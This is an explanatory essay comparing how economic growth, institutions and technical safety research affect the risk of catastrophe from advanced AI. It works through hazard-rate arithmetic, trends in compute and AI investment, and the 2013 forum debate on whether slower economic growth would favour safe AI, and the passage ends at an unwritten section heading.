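# Economic growth, institutions and technical safety work: which matters most for AI risk?

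## What is being compared, and what "more important" can mean

AI risk is the probability that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss, including the loss of human control over the future. Estimates vary a lot. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, draws its main evidence on expert opinion from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. People who take such estimates seriously disagree about what drives the risk. Some point to the speed of economic growth, others to the laws and rivalries that surround AI developers, and others to the research meant to keep AI systems under control.

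A useful way to compare economic growth, institutions and technical safety work is to ask which change would affect AI risk most: a change in the growth rate of the world economy, in the rules that bind AI developers, or in the amount of safety that a year of research yields.

### The three groups of factors

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's total output. A realistic change might be growth half a percentage point higher each year for a decade. Ambitious reforms of trade, housing and migration could perhaps achieve this, and the economy would end up about 5 percent larger than without the change.

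Institutions are the laws, agreements, market structures and political habits that determine who may build what, how fast and with what checks. A realistic change would be a law that forbids the release of a powerful model until outside evaluators have tested it. A bigger change would be a single limit on the pace of development that binds every developer.

Technical safety work is research and engineering that make AI systems behave as intended or reveal when they do not. It includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does). A realistic change here might be to double the number of researchers. That would double the effort, but the results could grow by much more or much less. They would improve very little, for example, if the field were stuck on a wrong idea.

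A growth rate, a law and a research finding are very different things, but they seem comparable because they all act on AI risk. The philosopher Elliott Sober conjectured that it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributes only when the causes produce their effects in commensurable ways. Northcott, another philosopher, seems right to reply that causes are commensurable as long as they act on the same effect.

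"Growth" needs more care than the other two terms because people use it for economic output, technological progress and spending on AI, which can move in different directions. A country can raise its output by putting more people to work without inventing anything, and companies can spend heavily on data centers while the rest of the economy stalls. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether 1 percent growth would be safer than 4 percent ("FAI" is friendly AI, or AI with benevolent aims). One reader answered that technological growth is what matters and that economic growth is only a proxy for it. The reader added that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but speed up research with military uses. Another reader said that the question has no definite answer unless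 it specifies what caused the change in growth. A slowdown from an aging workforce and one from a trade war might look identical in the output figures but affect AI quite differently.

The same distinction matters in formal models. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) mostly studies a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which protective and dangerous technologies both arrive sooner. It also gives an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable and only the dangerous technology speeds up. With the paper's numbers, the chance of long-run survival then drops to zero. A boom in AI spending looks more like the second case, so a finding that general growth is safe does not apply to it.

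### Measuring the danger over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of survival then follows from a single formula:

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk), where e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative risk is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of survival is e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1.

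These terms make some arguments about speed easier to check. If a policy stretches that dangerous year to two years and the monthly hazard stays at 1 percent, the cumulative risk doubles. If people use the extra time to cut the hazard to 0.4 percent a month, the total falls to 0.096 and the probability of catastrophe to about 9 percent. Stretching the period helps only if it more than halves the monthly hazard, to below 0.5 percent.

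Under the formula, the value of a safety measure also depends on how dangerous the situation already is. Cutting cumulative risk from 0.12 to 0.02 adds about nine percentage points to the chance of survival. An equal cut from 2 to 1.9 adds only about one and a half points, because catastrophe remains very likely.

Hazards also differ in what makes their risk accumulate. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous technology or situation exists. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum reference page that credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example that an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

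Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from developing a new technology. Its total does not generally depend on how long the development takes.

Whether growth matters at all can depend on the type of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through a case of state risk with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year that is still rising with technology. A sudden ten-year leap in technology spares civilization ten years of exposure, which removes about 0.011 of cumulative risk and raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 percent to just under 66 percent. If there is instead a fixed chance of disaster each time someone develops a risky technology, the leap does not change the chance of survival, because the same technologies are developed sooner. Avoiding that risk would require permanently stopping their development.

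AI risk probably includes both transition risk and risk that accumulates over time, in proportions that nobody has measured. The EA Forum page offers AI as perhaps the clearest example of transition risk. If ten successive generations of AI each carry a one-off hazard of 0.01, the total transition risk is 0.1 whether they arrive a month or a year apart, provided nobody uses the longer gaps to make later generations safer. But powerful systems that nobody fully understands and that are running in many places at once add some danger every month.

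### Four meanings of "more important"

People who call one factor "more important" than another may have any of four things in mind.

One question is whether more of a given factor raises or lowers AI risk. For general economic growth, the answer is disputed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that faster growth raises the hazard rate in a world run by transformative AI where nobody mitigates the risk. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive once some risky technology exists. Both results can be correct because the papers make very different assumptions.

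Another meaning of "more important" is the size of the effect of a realistic change, which is AI risk with the change minus AI risk without it, everything else held fixed. The comparison uses realistic changes because the factors have no common unit. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, a review of statistical methods for ranking causes, points out that the estimated effect of a person's height jumps when the analyst switches from centimeters to meters. Comparing an effect per percentage point of growth with an effect per treaty is even less meaningful. The effect of a realistic change is also easily confused with the effect of eliminating a factor entirely. The philosopher Toby Ord told Fitch in an interview that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk over the coming century would disappear if one could rule out war between great powers. No government can rule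 it out, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of any policy.

Importance can also mean the share of the variation between possible futures that a factor explains. In this sense, the most important fact a forecaster could learn about 2040 is the one that best separates good futures from bad ones. Correlation is a poor guide even to this kind of importance. *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects* (Stratton and Thor, 2026) separates the variation a factor predicts from the variation it causes, and finds that class size predicts 8 percent of the variation in reading scores but causes only 3 percent.

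Finally, "more important" can mean that a given effort directed at the factor would change AI risk more. A factor can have an enormous effect on risk and still be a poor use of money if spending hardly changes it. Yudkowsky, for example, thought slower growth might well be good news, but that any deliberate attempt to slow the world economy would probably achieve very little.

An invented example shows how widely these senses of "more important" can differ. Suppose each extra percentage point of growth adds 2 points to AI risk, a common rule removes 8 points, and a doubling of the yield of safety research removes 4. Suppose too that the effects add and the factors vary independently. The best available growth policy shifts growth by half a percentage point, but luck makes growth either 1 or 5 percent, with equal odds. The common rule has a 5 percent chance of coming about, and the doubling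 has a 50 percent chance. A billion dollars can shift growth by a thousandth of a percentage point, raise the chance of the common rule by 1 percentage point, or raise the chance of the doubling by 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Economic growth | Common rule | Yield of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (more of it) | raises risk | lowers risk | lowers risk |
| Size for a realistic change | 1 point | 8 points | 4 points |
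| Share of variation explained | about 70% | about 13% | about 17% |
| Moved by $1 billion | 0.002 points | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |

The shares come from the variance each factor contributes, which is 16 for growth, about 3 for the common rule and 4 for safety research. The common rule is the most important factor by size, growth by share of variation, and safety research by effect per billion dollars. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which factor matters most. The sign of an effect shows which direction to push a factor, but doesn't rank the factors.

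The share of variation is the most misleading of these measures. Suppose politics shifts and the common rule, once unlikely to be adopted, now has an even chance. Its share jumps from 13 to about 44 percent, although the rule itself still removes exactly 8 points. The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized this kind of reasoning about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). Northcott extends the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring how strong a cause is. The same problem appears in real data. Stratton and Thor find that sodium raises blood pressure by similar amounts in men and women but explains far less of the variation among women.

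To judge which change would affect AI risk most, the right measure is the size of the effect a realistic change in each factor would have, once we know whether it raises or lowers risk. A donor or government with a fixed budget also needs to know how much its efforts can change each factor. The share of variation in risk that a factor explains is useful for forecasting and deciding what to watch, but it is a bad basis for choosing what to do.

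### The factors cause one another

The invented example let the three factors vary independently, but in reality they affect one another. In Leigh's framework, from the Australian Treasury lecture, extinction risk depends on the stocks of dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Institutions affect both stocks because they shape which kinds of innovation are profitable. Growth also affects both, since it helps produce dangerous technologies and has paid for sanitation, health systems and more capable states. Safety research in turn affects institutions, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without a test that detects them.

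That last link can make it impossible to divide up the credit. Suppose AI risk is 20 percent with neither the law nor the test, or with only one of them, and 10 percent with both. Removing either one would eliminate the whole benefit of ten percentage points. Each is therefore responsible for all ten points, and there is no sensible way to make their shares add up to 100 percent.

Statisticians face a milder form of this problem whenever causes are correlated. Grömping explains that if an analyst adds correlated factors to a regression one at a time and credits each with the improvement in fit, the credit depends on the order in which they are added. The review concludes that importance measures in general still lack a convincing theoretical basis, and that they suit rough assessments where nobody has a good theory of the subject.

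A theory adds an account of the routes by which a factor affects AI risk. Suppose half a point of extra growth adds 1 point to AI risk by bringing powerful AI forward, and removes 0.6 points by enlarging safety budgets. The total effect of growth is then 0.4 points. Comparing that 0.4 with the full benefit of safety research counts the 0.6 twice, once as a credit to growth and once as a credit to research. Looking only at the earlier arrival of AI makes growth seem more than twice as dangerous as it is. The two routes can also change separately. If governments set safety budgets regardless of national income, the 0.6 disappears and growth adds the full point of risk.

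## How economic growth changes the date when powerful AI arrives

Faster growth could bring powerful AI forward because a richer world has more money to spend on building it. Four quantities link the size of the economy to the strength of its AI systems, and they multiply:

effective computing power = world output × share of output spent on AI × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

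Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. If better methods or better training data let them match last year's system with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. A given capability, such as AI that can replace a top researcher, arrives when effective computing power passes some threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, but it barely changes the effect of growth on the date.

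### How fast each term grows

World output grows by roughly 3 percent a year, and the other three terms grow much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, gives the rates as of November 2026. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Because world output grows only 1.03-fold a year, the share of it spent on the largest training runs must have grown about 3.4-fold a year.

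The same calculation applies to the whole industry. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Yearly growth factor | Largest training runs | All AI chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| World output (assumed) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Share spent on AI | 3.4 | 1.65 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 | 1.49 |
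| Product of the three | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Computing power, measured directly | 5 | 2.5 |

The products match the direct measurements very closely, but part of the agreement is luck, because the rates cover different periods and some of the cloud companies' spending is unrelated to AI.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest term to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The underlying estimates range from 1.1 to 300, mostly because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used and because models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for long trends to show. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year by tracking the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance, then removing the part that comes from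 cheaper hardware.

If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, which is a guess, effective computing power for the largest training runs grows about 52-fold a year, or 5.7 doublings. Growth in world output accounts for 0.04 of those doublings, less than 1 percent of the total. Even if algorithms improve only 2-fold a year, its share is still just over 1 percent.

### What ten years of faster growth would buy

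Suppose the world economy grows at 4 percent a year for ten years instead of 3. It ends up (1.04/1.03)^10 = 1.10 times as large, or 10 percent larger. If AI takes a fixed share of output, spending on AI is also 10 percent higher. Suppose too that AI spending doubles every year for other reasons. The richer world then reaches any given level of AI spending earlier by

log2(1.10) = 0.1375 years, or about 50 days.

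A decade of strong economic growth therefore brings powerful AI forward by about 50 days. If a quantity doubles every year, raising it by 10 percent makes it reach any given level about 50 days sooner, so this estimate doesn't depend on the unknown threshold for powerful AI.

The effect is even smaller if powerful AI is close. If it is two years away, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes the economy only 2 percent larger by then, which brings AI forward by ten days. Even that shift requires money to turn into computing power immediately, but a very large data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

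The 50-day gain assumes that spending doubles every year, which is a round number, and the gain is proportional to the doubling time. The computing power of the largest training runs doubles every 5.2 months, which cuts the gain to about three weeks. Including better algorithms could cut it further, to about nine days, if algorithms improve independently of economic output. But if improving them takes experiments that need computing power, extra output speeds up algorithms too, and the gain is again about three weeks.

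### When the answer stops being small

Extra growth matters more when everything else slows down. The table shows what an economy 10 percent larger is worth under different conditions.

| What keeps growing | Doubling time | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 5.2 months | 3 weeks |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 9 months | 5 weeks |
| AI spending, in the example | 1 year | 7 weeks |
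| Output and chip performance, with AI's share fixed | 19 months | 12 weeks |
| Output alone | 23 years | 3.2 years |

The last two rows could become relevant, because AI investment can't keep doubling as a share of output. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that AI investment will reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027, and says investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent. One more doubling would take AI investment to the top of that range.

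The leading developers could keep expanding quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, even if the total stops rising so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, a 20 percent share becomes about 80 percent within five years. After that, keeping up the pace would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI sped up the economy dramatically. General economic growth, which isn't a real constraint on AI today, would then become one.

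Faster growth matters more the longer it lasts. Growing at 4 rather than 3 percent makes the economy 62 percent larger after fifty years and 2.6 times as large after a century. With AI spending doubling every year, the larger economy would bring powerful AI forward by eight months in the first case and seventeen in the second. These figures leave out most of what a century of growth does, since richer societies also train more scientists and build the industries that make better chips. In the extreme case, where the state of technology depends only on how rich the world is, a world growing at 4 percent reaches in 75 years what a world growing at 3 percent reaches in 100. Over a century, the true effect must lie between seventeen months and twenty-five years, a range too wide to be very useful. Over a decade, the extreme case is implausible, because chips and algorithms have been improving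 many times faster than incomes.

Growth would have a larger effect if it were concentrated in computing. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 0.9 percent of world output in 2026. If all of the extra 10 percent of output went into AI, spending on it would be about twelve times as high. If spending would otherwise double every year, it would reach that level 3.6 years early. Even a tenth of the extra output would bring spending forward by thirteen months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because chip factories couldn't expand that fast and much of the money would go into higher prices. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that US computer prices, after falling for decades, rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

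### What moves the share spent on AI

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 percent of world output in 2026 to 1.3 percent in 2027. In the example, that rise brings powerful AI more than six months earlier than a constant share would. The world economy would have to grow at 4 rather than 3 percent a year for 38 years to raise AI spending by as much.

Cheaper computing does not by itself raise information technology's share of output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides (Jones, 2025), shows that this share has stayed between about 2 and 3.2 percent in the US since 1985. Computers spread everywhere over that period, but their rapidly falling prices kept the share in that range. Something else must therefore explain the AI boom, and the most obvious candidate is how much investors and executives expect AI to earn.

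Those expectations can change within months. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a little over $640 billion during the year. By July their plans totaled $720 billion to $745 billion. That increase was larger than the 10 percent that a decade of faster growth would add. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

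Expectations can also fall. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported record quarterly profits in July and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion, its shares dropped more than 7 percent, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). That month, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that such plans could threaten the credit quality of six of the biggest spenders.

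Access to capital determines how far a company can spend ahead of its income. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips that Anthropic leases. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected part, which is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

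Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. That seems right for 2026, but lenders made their decisions during a boom, with guarantees from companies whose fortunes depend on AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also shows that capital spending at the five large technology companies doing the building is on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

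Government programs have been small next to private spending. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, according to ING's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026). Four companies now spend that much in just over three weeks. Governments probably have more influence through the price and availability of chips. For instance, the Trump administration has largely exempted AI hardware from its broad tariffs, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports.

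Export controls mainly reduce how much computing power a dollar buys, and only in the countries they target. US rules restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's own chips has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, and it can't isolate the effect of the controls. Still, no plausible difference in economic growth rates could open or close a 14-fold gap within a decade.

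### What a crash or a slowdown would do

Financing booms do end. US spending on telecom and fiber networks peaked at 1.2 percent of output in 2000 and then collapsed, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). The paper cites a consensus forecast that the largest cloud companies will spend about 3 percent of output a year from 2027 to 2029.

Suppose a loss of confidence froze AI spending for two years and growth then resumed at its old rate. Chips would still get 49 percent better per dollar each year, so the computing power sold would grow 1.49-fold a year during the freeze instead of 2.5-fold. After two years, it would be 2.8 times lower than without the freeze, a delay of a little over a year. By the same measure, an economy 10 percent larger would reach a given level of computing power sold five weeks sooner. The freeze would probably delay capabilities less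 than chip sales, because the chips already installed would keep running.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct study of such a slowdown. It measures an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

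In their model the time horizon depends on training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find as the field advances. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power. Since both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates in the data, one has to be proportional to the other:

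growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power, where c is a constant.

If the growth of computing power halves, progress in the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues then applied this to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

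The authors tested one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share training methods. A single slope relating computing power to time horizon fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude. However, the curve flattened a little at the top, and the authors do not regard evidence from two families as decisive.

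The larger doubt is whether computing power, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems could do research and improve algorithms without many more chips, a slump in spending would delay powerful AI much less. Epoch AI's review of algorithmic progress contains evidence on both sides. Replacing an older design with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gave a gain of about 6-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger, so some improvements deliver their full benefit only in large runs. But according to the review, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in the computing power used for training, probably because of better data.

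*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how governments could verify limits on AI, assumes a weaker link. In its model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to research. Losing three quarters of that computing power halves the pace, and adding 10 percent raises it by just under 5 percent. The square root is an assumption chosen for the calibration, but under either model a financing crash would move the date far more than an ordinary change in growth. Whether a later date would be safer depends on how people use the extra time.

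### AI spending as a cause of growth

Recent data show the effect of AI on growth rather than the effect of growth on AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's second estimate. Consumer spending contributed 2.78 percentage points, fixed investment 2.10, inventories 1.64 and government 0.97, while trade subtracted 3.21 (Freedom Bunker, *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%*, 2026). Business investment grew at its fastest rate since 2020, mostly through equipment and software.

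The national accounts don't record AI separately, and much of the hardware comes from abroad. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, the accounts count it as investment and then subtract it as an import, because nobody in the United States produced it. The two entries roughly cancel, so it would be wrong to read the investment alone as growth or the subtraction alone as damage to the economy.

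In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) correct for imports. According to Axios, they estimate that AI investment contributed 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment contributed about 0.75 points before imports were subtracted and only 0.14 afterward.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to US growth depend almost as much on which spending is counted as on how imports are treated. Knightley finds that investment in information processing, software and data centers accounted for 50 percent of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36 percent. After allowing for spending unrelated to AI, Knightley estimates that AI investment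 accounted for about a third of growth.

Growth and AI progress would rise and fall together even if growth had no effect on AI, partly because optimism about AI raises both. It increases investment in data centers, and it raises share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more. Knightley roughly estimates that this extra consumption adds up to 0.44 percent of US output. A researcher who compared growth with AI progress across quarters would attribute the whole correlation to growth's effect on AI.

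A better test would look at parts of the economy that AI does not drive, and Knightley's figures allow a crude version. Business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026, and housing was also weak. Over the same period, real investment in computers and software kept rising, to 62 percent above its early 2022 level. If general prosperity determined how fast AI spending grew, that investment should have weakened too.

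The same episode can't rule out an effect in a deep recession. The cloud companies pay for much of their building with profits from advertising and other ordinary business, and a slump that cut those profits could also frighten lenders. AI's share of output would then fall, whereas the 50-day example assumes it stays fixed. If AI spending changed by 5 percent for every 1 percent change in output, an economy 10 percent larger would bring powerful AI forward by about eight months instead of 50 days. Nobody seems to have measured that elasticity, and the boom years since 2023 include no recession from which to estimate it.

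## Whether slower growth gives safety research more useful time

Losing 50 days to a decade of faster growth would matter most if safety researchers needed that time more than AI developers did. In his 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky argued that they do. The post and its replies contain most of the arguments people still make about growth and AI safety.

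### Why the order of the work would matter

Yudkowsky assumed that the future depends on a race between AI with benevolent aims and AI without them. He thought humanity would most likely lose this race for lack of a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without changing its goals. The theory would take a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last. Developers could reach unsafe AI by combining many parts that work, without understanding why, and many people can share that job. Unsafe AI would probably also gain more from computing power. Growth brings more researchers and computers to both efforts, so on these premises it helps unsafe AI more.

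Faster growth can bring unsafe AI before safe AI if safety work is harder to divide among researchers. Suppose safe AI needs ten insights, and each takes two years and depends on the last. That takes twenty years, however many people work on it. Suppose unsafe AI needs 2,000 person-years of work that people can divide up freely. A hundred people would finish in twenty years, and two hundred would finish in ten. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields from one hundred to two hundred, unsafe AI arrives ten years before safe AI instead of at the same time.

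Yudkowsky expected the reply that a richer world would spend more on safety and produce more geniuses to work on it. He answered that a richer world would also spend more on AI in general, and that most AI work pushes toward unsafe AI.

Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should take or refuse opportunities to help the economy grow. He did not propose slowing it deliberately, which he thought ineffective and often risky. To keep the comparison fair, he suggested imagining that the world had gone through the development of 1913 to 2013 by 2003 instead. This is a much subtler difference than the one between a rich world and a poor one.

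Some readers doubted that safety work is especially sequential. One suspected that people generally see their own work as more sequential than others', and suggested testing this by asking researchers whether they would rather have two copies of themselves for six months or one for a year. Another reader argued that chip-making might be the more sequential activity, because semiconductor research already had all the money it could use. Extra growth would then do little for chip-making but would help safety research more, because that field was short of funds.

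### Wei Dai's numbers

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote often on the same forum, gave a version of the argument that doesn't need the distinction between sequential and parallel work. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000. Researchers do 10 units a year of the first kind and 1 unit a year of the second. If the economy never grows, unsafe AI arrives after 1,000 / 10 = 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year with the economy, the total work on unsafe AI after T years is

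10 × (e^(0.05T) − 1) / 0.05.

This reaches 1,000 when e^(0.05T) = 6, which gives T = ln 6 / 0.05, or about 36 years.

In both cases, safety research proceeds at a tenth of the pace of the other work, so it has produced 100 of its 2,000 units when unsafe AI arrives. Growth doesn't reduce the amount of safety research done by then in this example, but it removes 64 years in which something might happen to change the odds, such as a treaty or a surge of interest in safety. If such an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its chance is 63 percent over 100 years and 30 percent over 36. Growth would have to make the event 2.8 times as likely each year to compensate, and Dai doubted that it would.

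Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the movement of people concerned about AI risk, which was growing faster than the economy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, called this the strongest single argument that growth might be bad. But he replied that the argument depends on how strongly the movement's growth responds to economic growth. He expected an elasticity between zero and one, and was more confident that it was above zero than that it was below one. He did not know how anyone could measure it.

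It is possible to work out how large the elasticity has to be for growth to do no harm. Take an economy that is 10 percent larger after a decade of faster growth, with powerful AI arriving 50 days sooner. If the safety field grows by 21 percent a year, it is 2.6 percent smaller 50 days earlier. Growth makes up for this if the larger economy enlarges the field by at least 2.6 percent, which requires an elasticity of a little over a quarter. More generally,

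break-even elasticity = growth rate of the safety field / growth rate of AI spending,

using continuously compounded rates. Here that is 0.19 / 0.69, or about 0.28.

This comparison uses the size of the safety field when powerful AI arrives. If we instead count the total research done by then, the break-even elasticity is about a half, because most of the extra income comes late in the decade. If the safety field doubles every year, as AI spending does in the example, the break-even elasticity is one even when measured by the field's size. A fast-growing safety field therefore loses more from an earlier deadline. That supports Yudkowsky's point, although the gain or loss is a few percent of the field's work.

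### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher on AI alignment, thought the argument depended on too many uncertain claims. For growth to do harm in this way, he said, all of the following had to be true:

1. The most important thing about the future is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
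3. The result depends mainly on having a theory that keeps an AI's goals stable.
4. The main difficulty of that theory, compared with building unsafe AI, is that its steps must come in sequence.
5. An extra 1 percent of economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how much AI work people do in parallel.

Christiano gave each of these claims at most an even chance of being true, and put the chance that all five are true at less than 1 percent. He guessed that even if all five were true, one year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future only 0.002 percent worse. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives an expected loss of less than 0.00002 percent, which almost any other effect of growth would outweigh.

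Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Before the moon landing, a skeptic could have listed many things that supposedly had to go right, including some that turned out to be unnecessary, and left out the alternative routes. He also thought Christiano's probabilities were too low. He gave odds of at least 5 to 1 for the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the third and fourth together, and at least 10 to 1 for the fifth. He thought the second was irrelevant. If the odds are between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the first claim and 10 to 1 for the fifth, the combined probability is between 51 and 66 percent.

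Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Doctors make similar mistakes. Another participant in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* pointed out that such experiments show that people are inconsistent but not which way of asking is better. The experiments therefore can't settle whether Christiano's list was misleading.

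The dispute over the list matters less than it seems to, because combining Yudkowsky's 66 percent with Christiano's guess about the size of the harm still gives an expected loss of only about 0.0013 percent from a year of faster growth. Yudkowsky was defending a claim about the direction of the effect. He thought the case that work on unsafe AI is easier to do in parallel was stronger than the opposite case, and that this was enough to make growth look bad until somebody found a larger effect in the other direction.

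Christiano thought faster growth would change more than the dates of events, because it doesn't speed up everything equally. In his view, it mostly speeds up what people are trying to do, such as improving education, science and government. Aging and natural disasters keep their old pace, while wars and accidents speed up less than growth does. A faster-growing world therefore reaches any given technology after fewer wars and accidents.

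Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would help the people who have to decide whether to switch on a dangerous AI, since they would have the same scientific knowledge but less time to think. Christiano answered that better education and less international tension would make them more likely to notice a problem and wait. His answer depends partly on whether growth reduces conflict, which is a question about politics rather than research.

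Christiano also observed that economic progress in 1600 or 1800 surely did not matter mainly through its effect on AI research. The further away AI is, the more the indirect effects of growth dominate. That point now supports Yudkowsky's side, because the second claim on the list has become much more likely since 2013. With powerful AI possibly a few years away, growth has less time to improve schools and governments before AI arrives. It also has less time to speed up AI's arrival, so the effects on both sides of the argument are smaller than they were in 2013.

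### Whether growth makes research less parallel

Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's other premises but thought he had the effect of growth on parallel work backward. If output rises but population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. Self-driving cars and better coffee lids, for example, both leave researchers more time to think. One researcher can then do in sequence work that several would otherwise have shared. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not change, but each effectively works for longer before a beginner takes over. On this view, growth acts more like extra time for research than like lost time.

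The argument works best when growth comes from higher productivity rather than from more workers, and when the productivity gains reach research. If they reach it fully, a safety researcher gets about half a year of extra work done in a decade when growth is one percentage point faster, much more than the 50 days lost. The extra work makes up for the lost days if a little over a quarter of the productivity gains reach research. However, the same gains would make AI developers more productive. If developers benefited equally, powerful AI would arrive even earlier, and the safety researcher would have little or no advantage.

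Grace's point about beginners matters less if advanced AI arrives soon. A typical career lasts decades, so few of today's researchers would retire in the next five years. Many productivity gains also don't help anyone think faster. For example, a more efficient steel mill raises output per person without shortening the time it takes to understand a proof.

The debate left both Yudkowsky and Dai less certain that growth was bad, though neither gave up the idea. The field they were arguing about barely existed then, and some of their premises can now be tested.

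### Which safety research people can do in parallel

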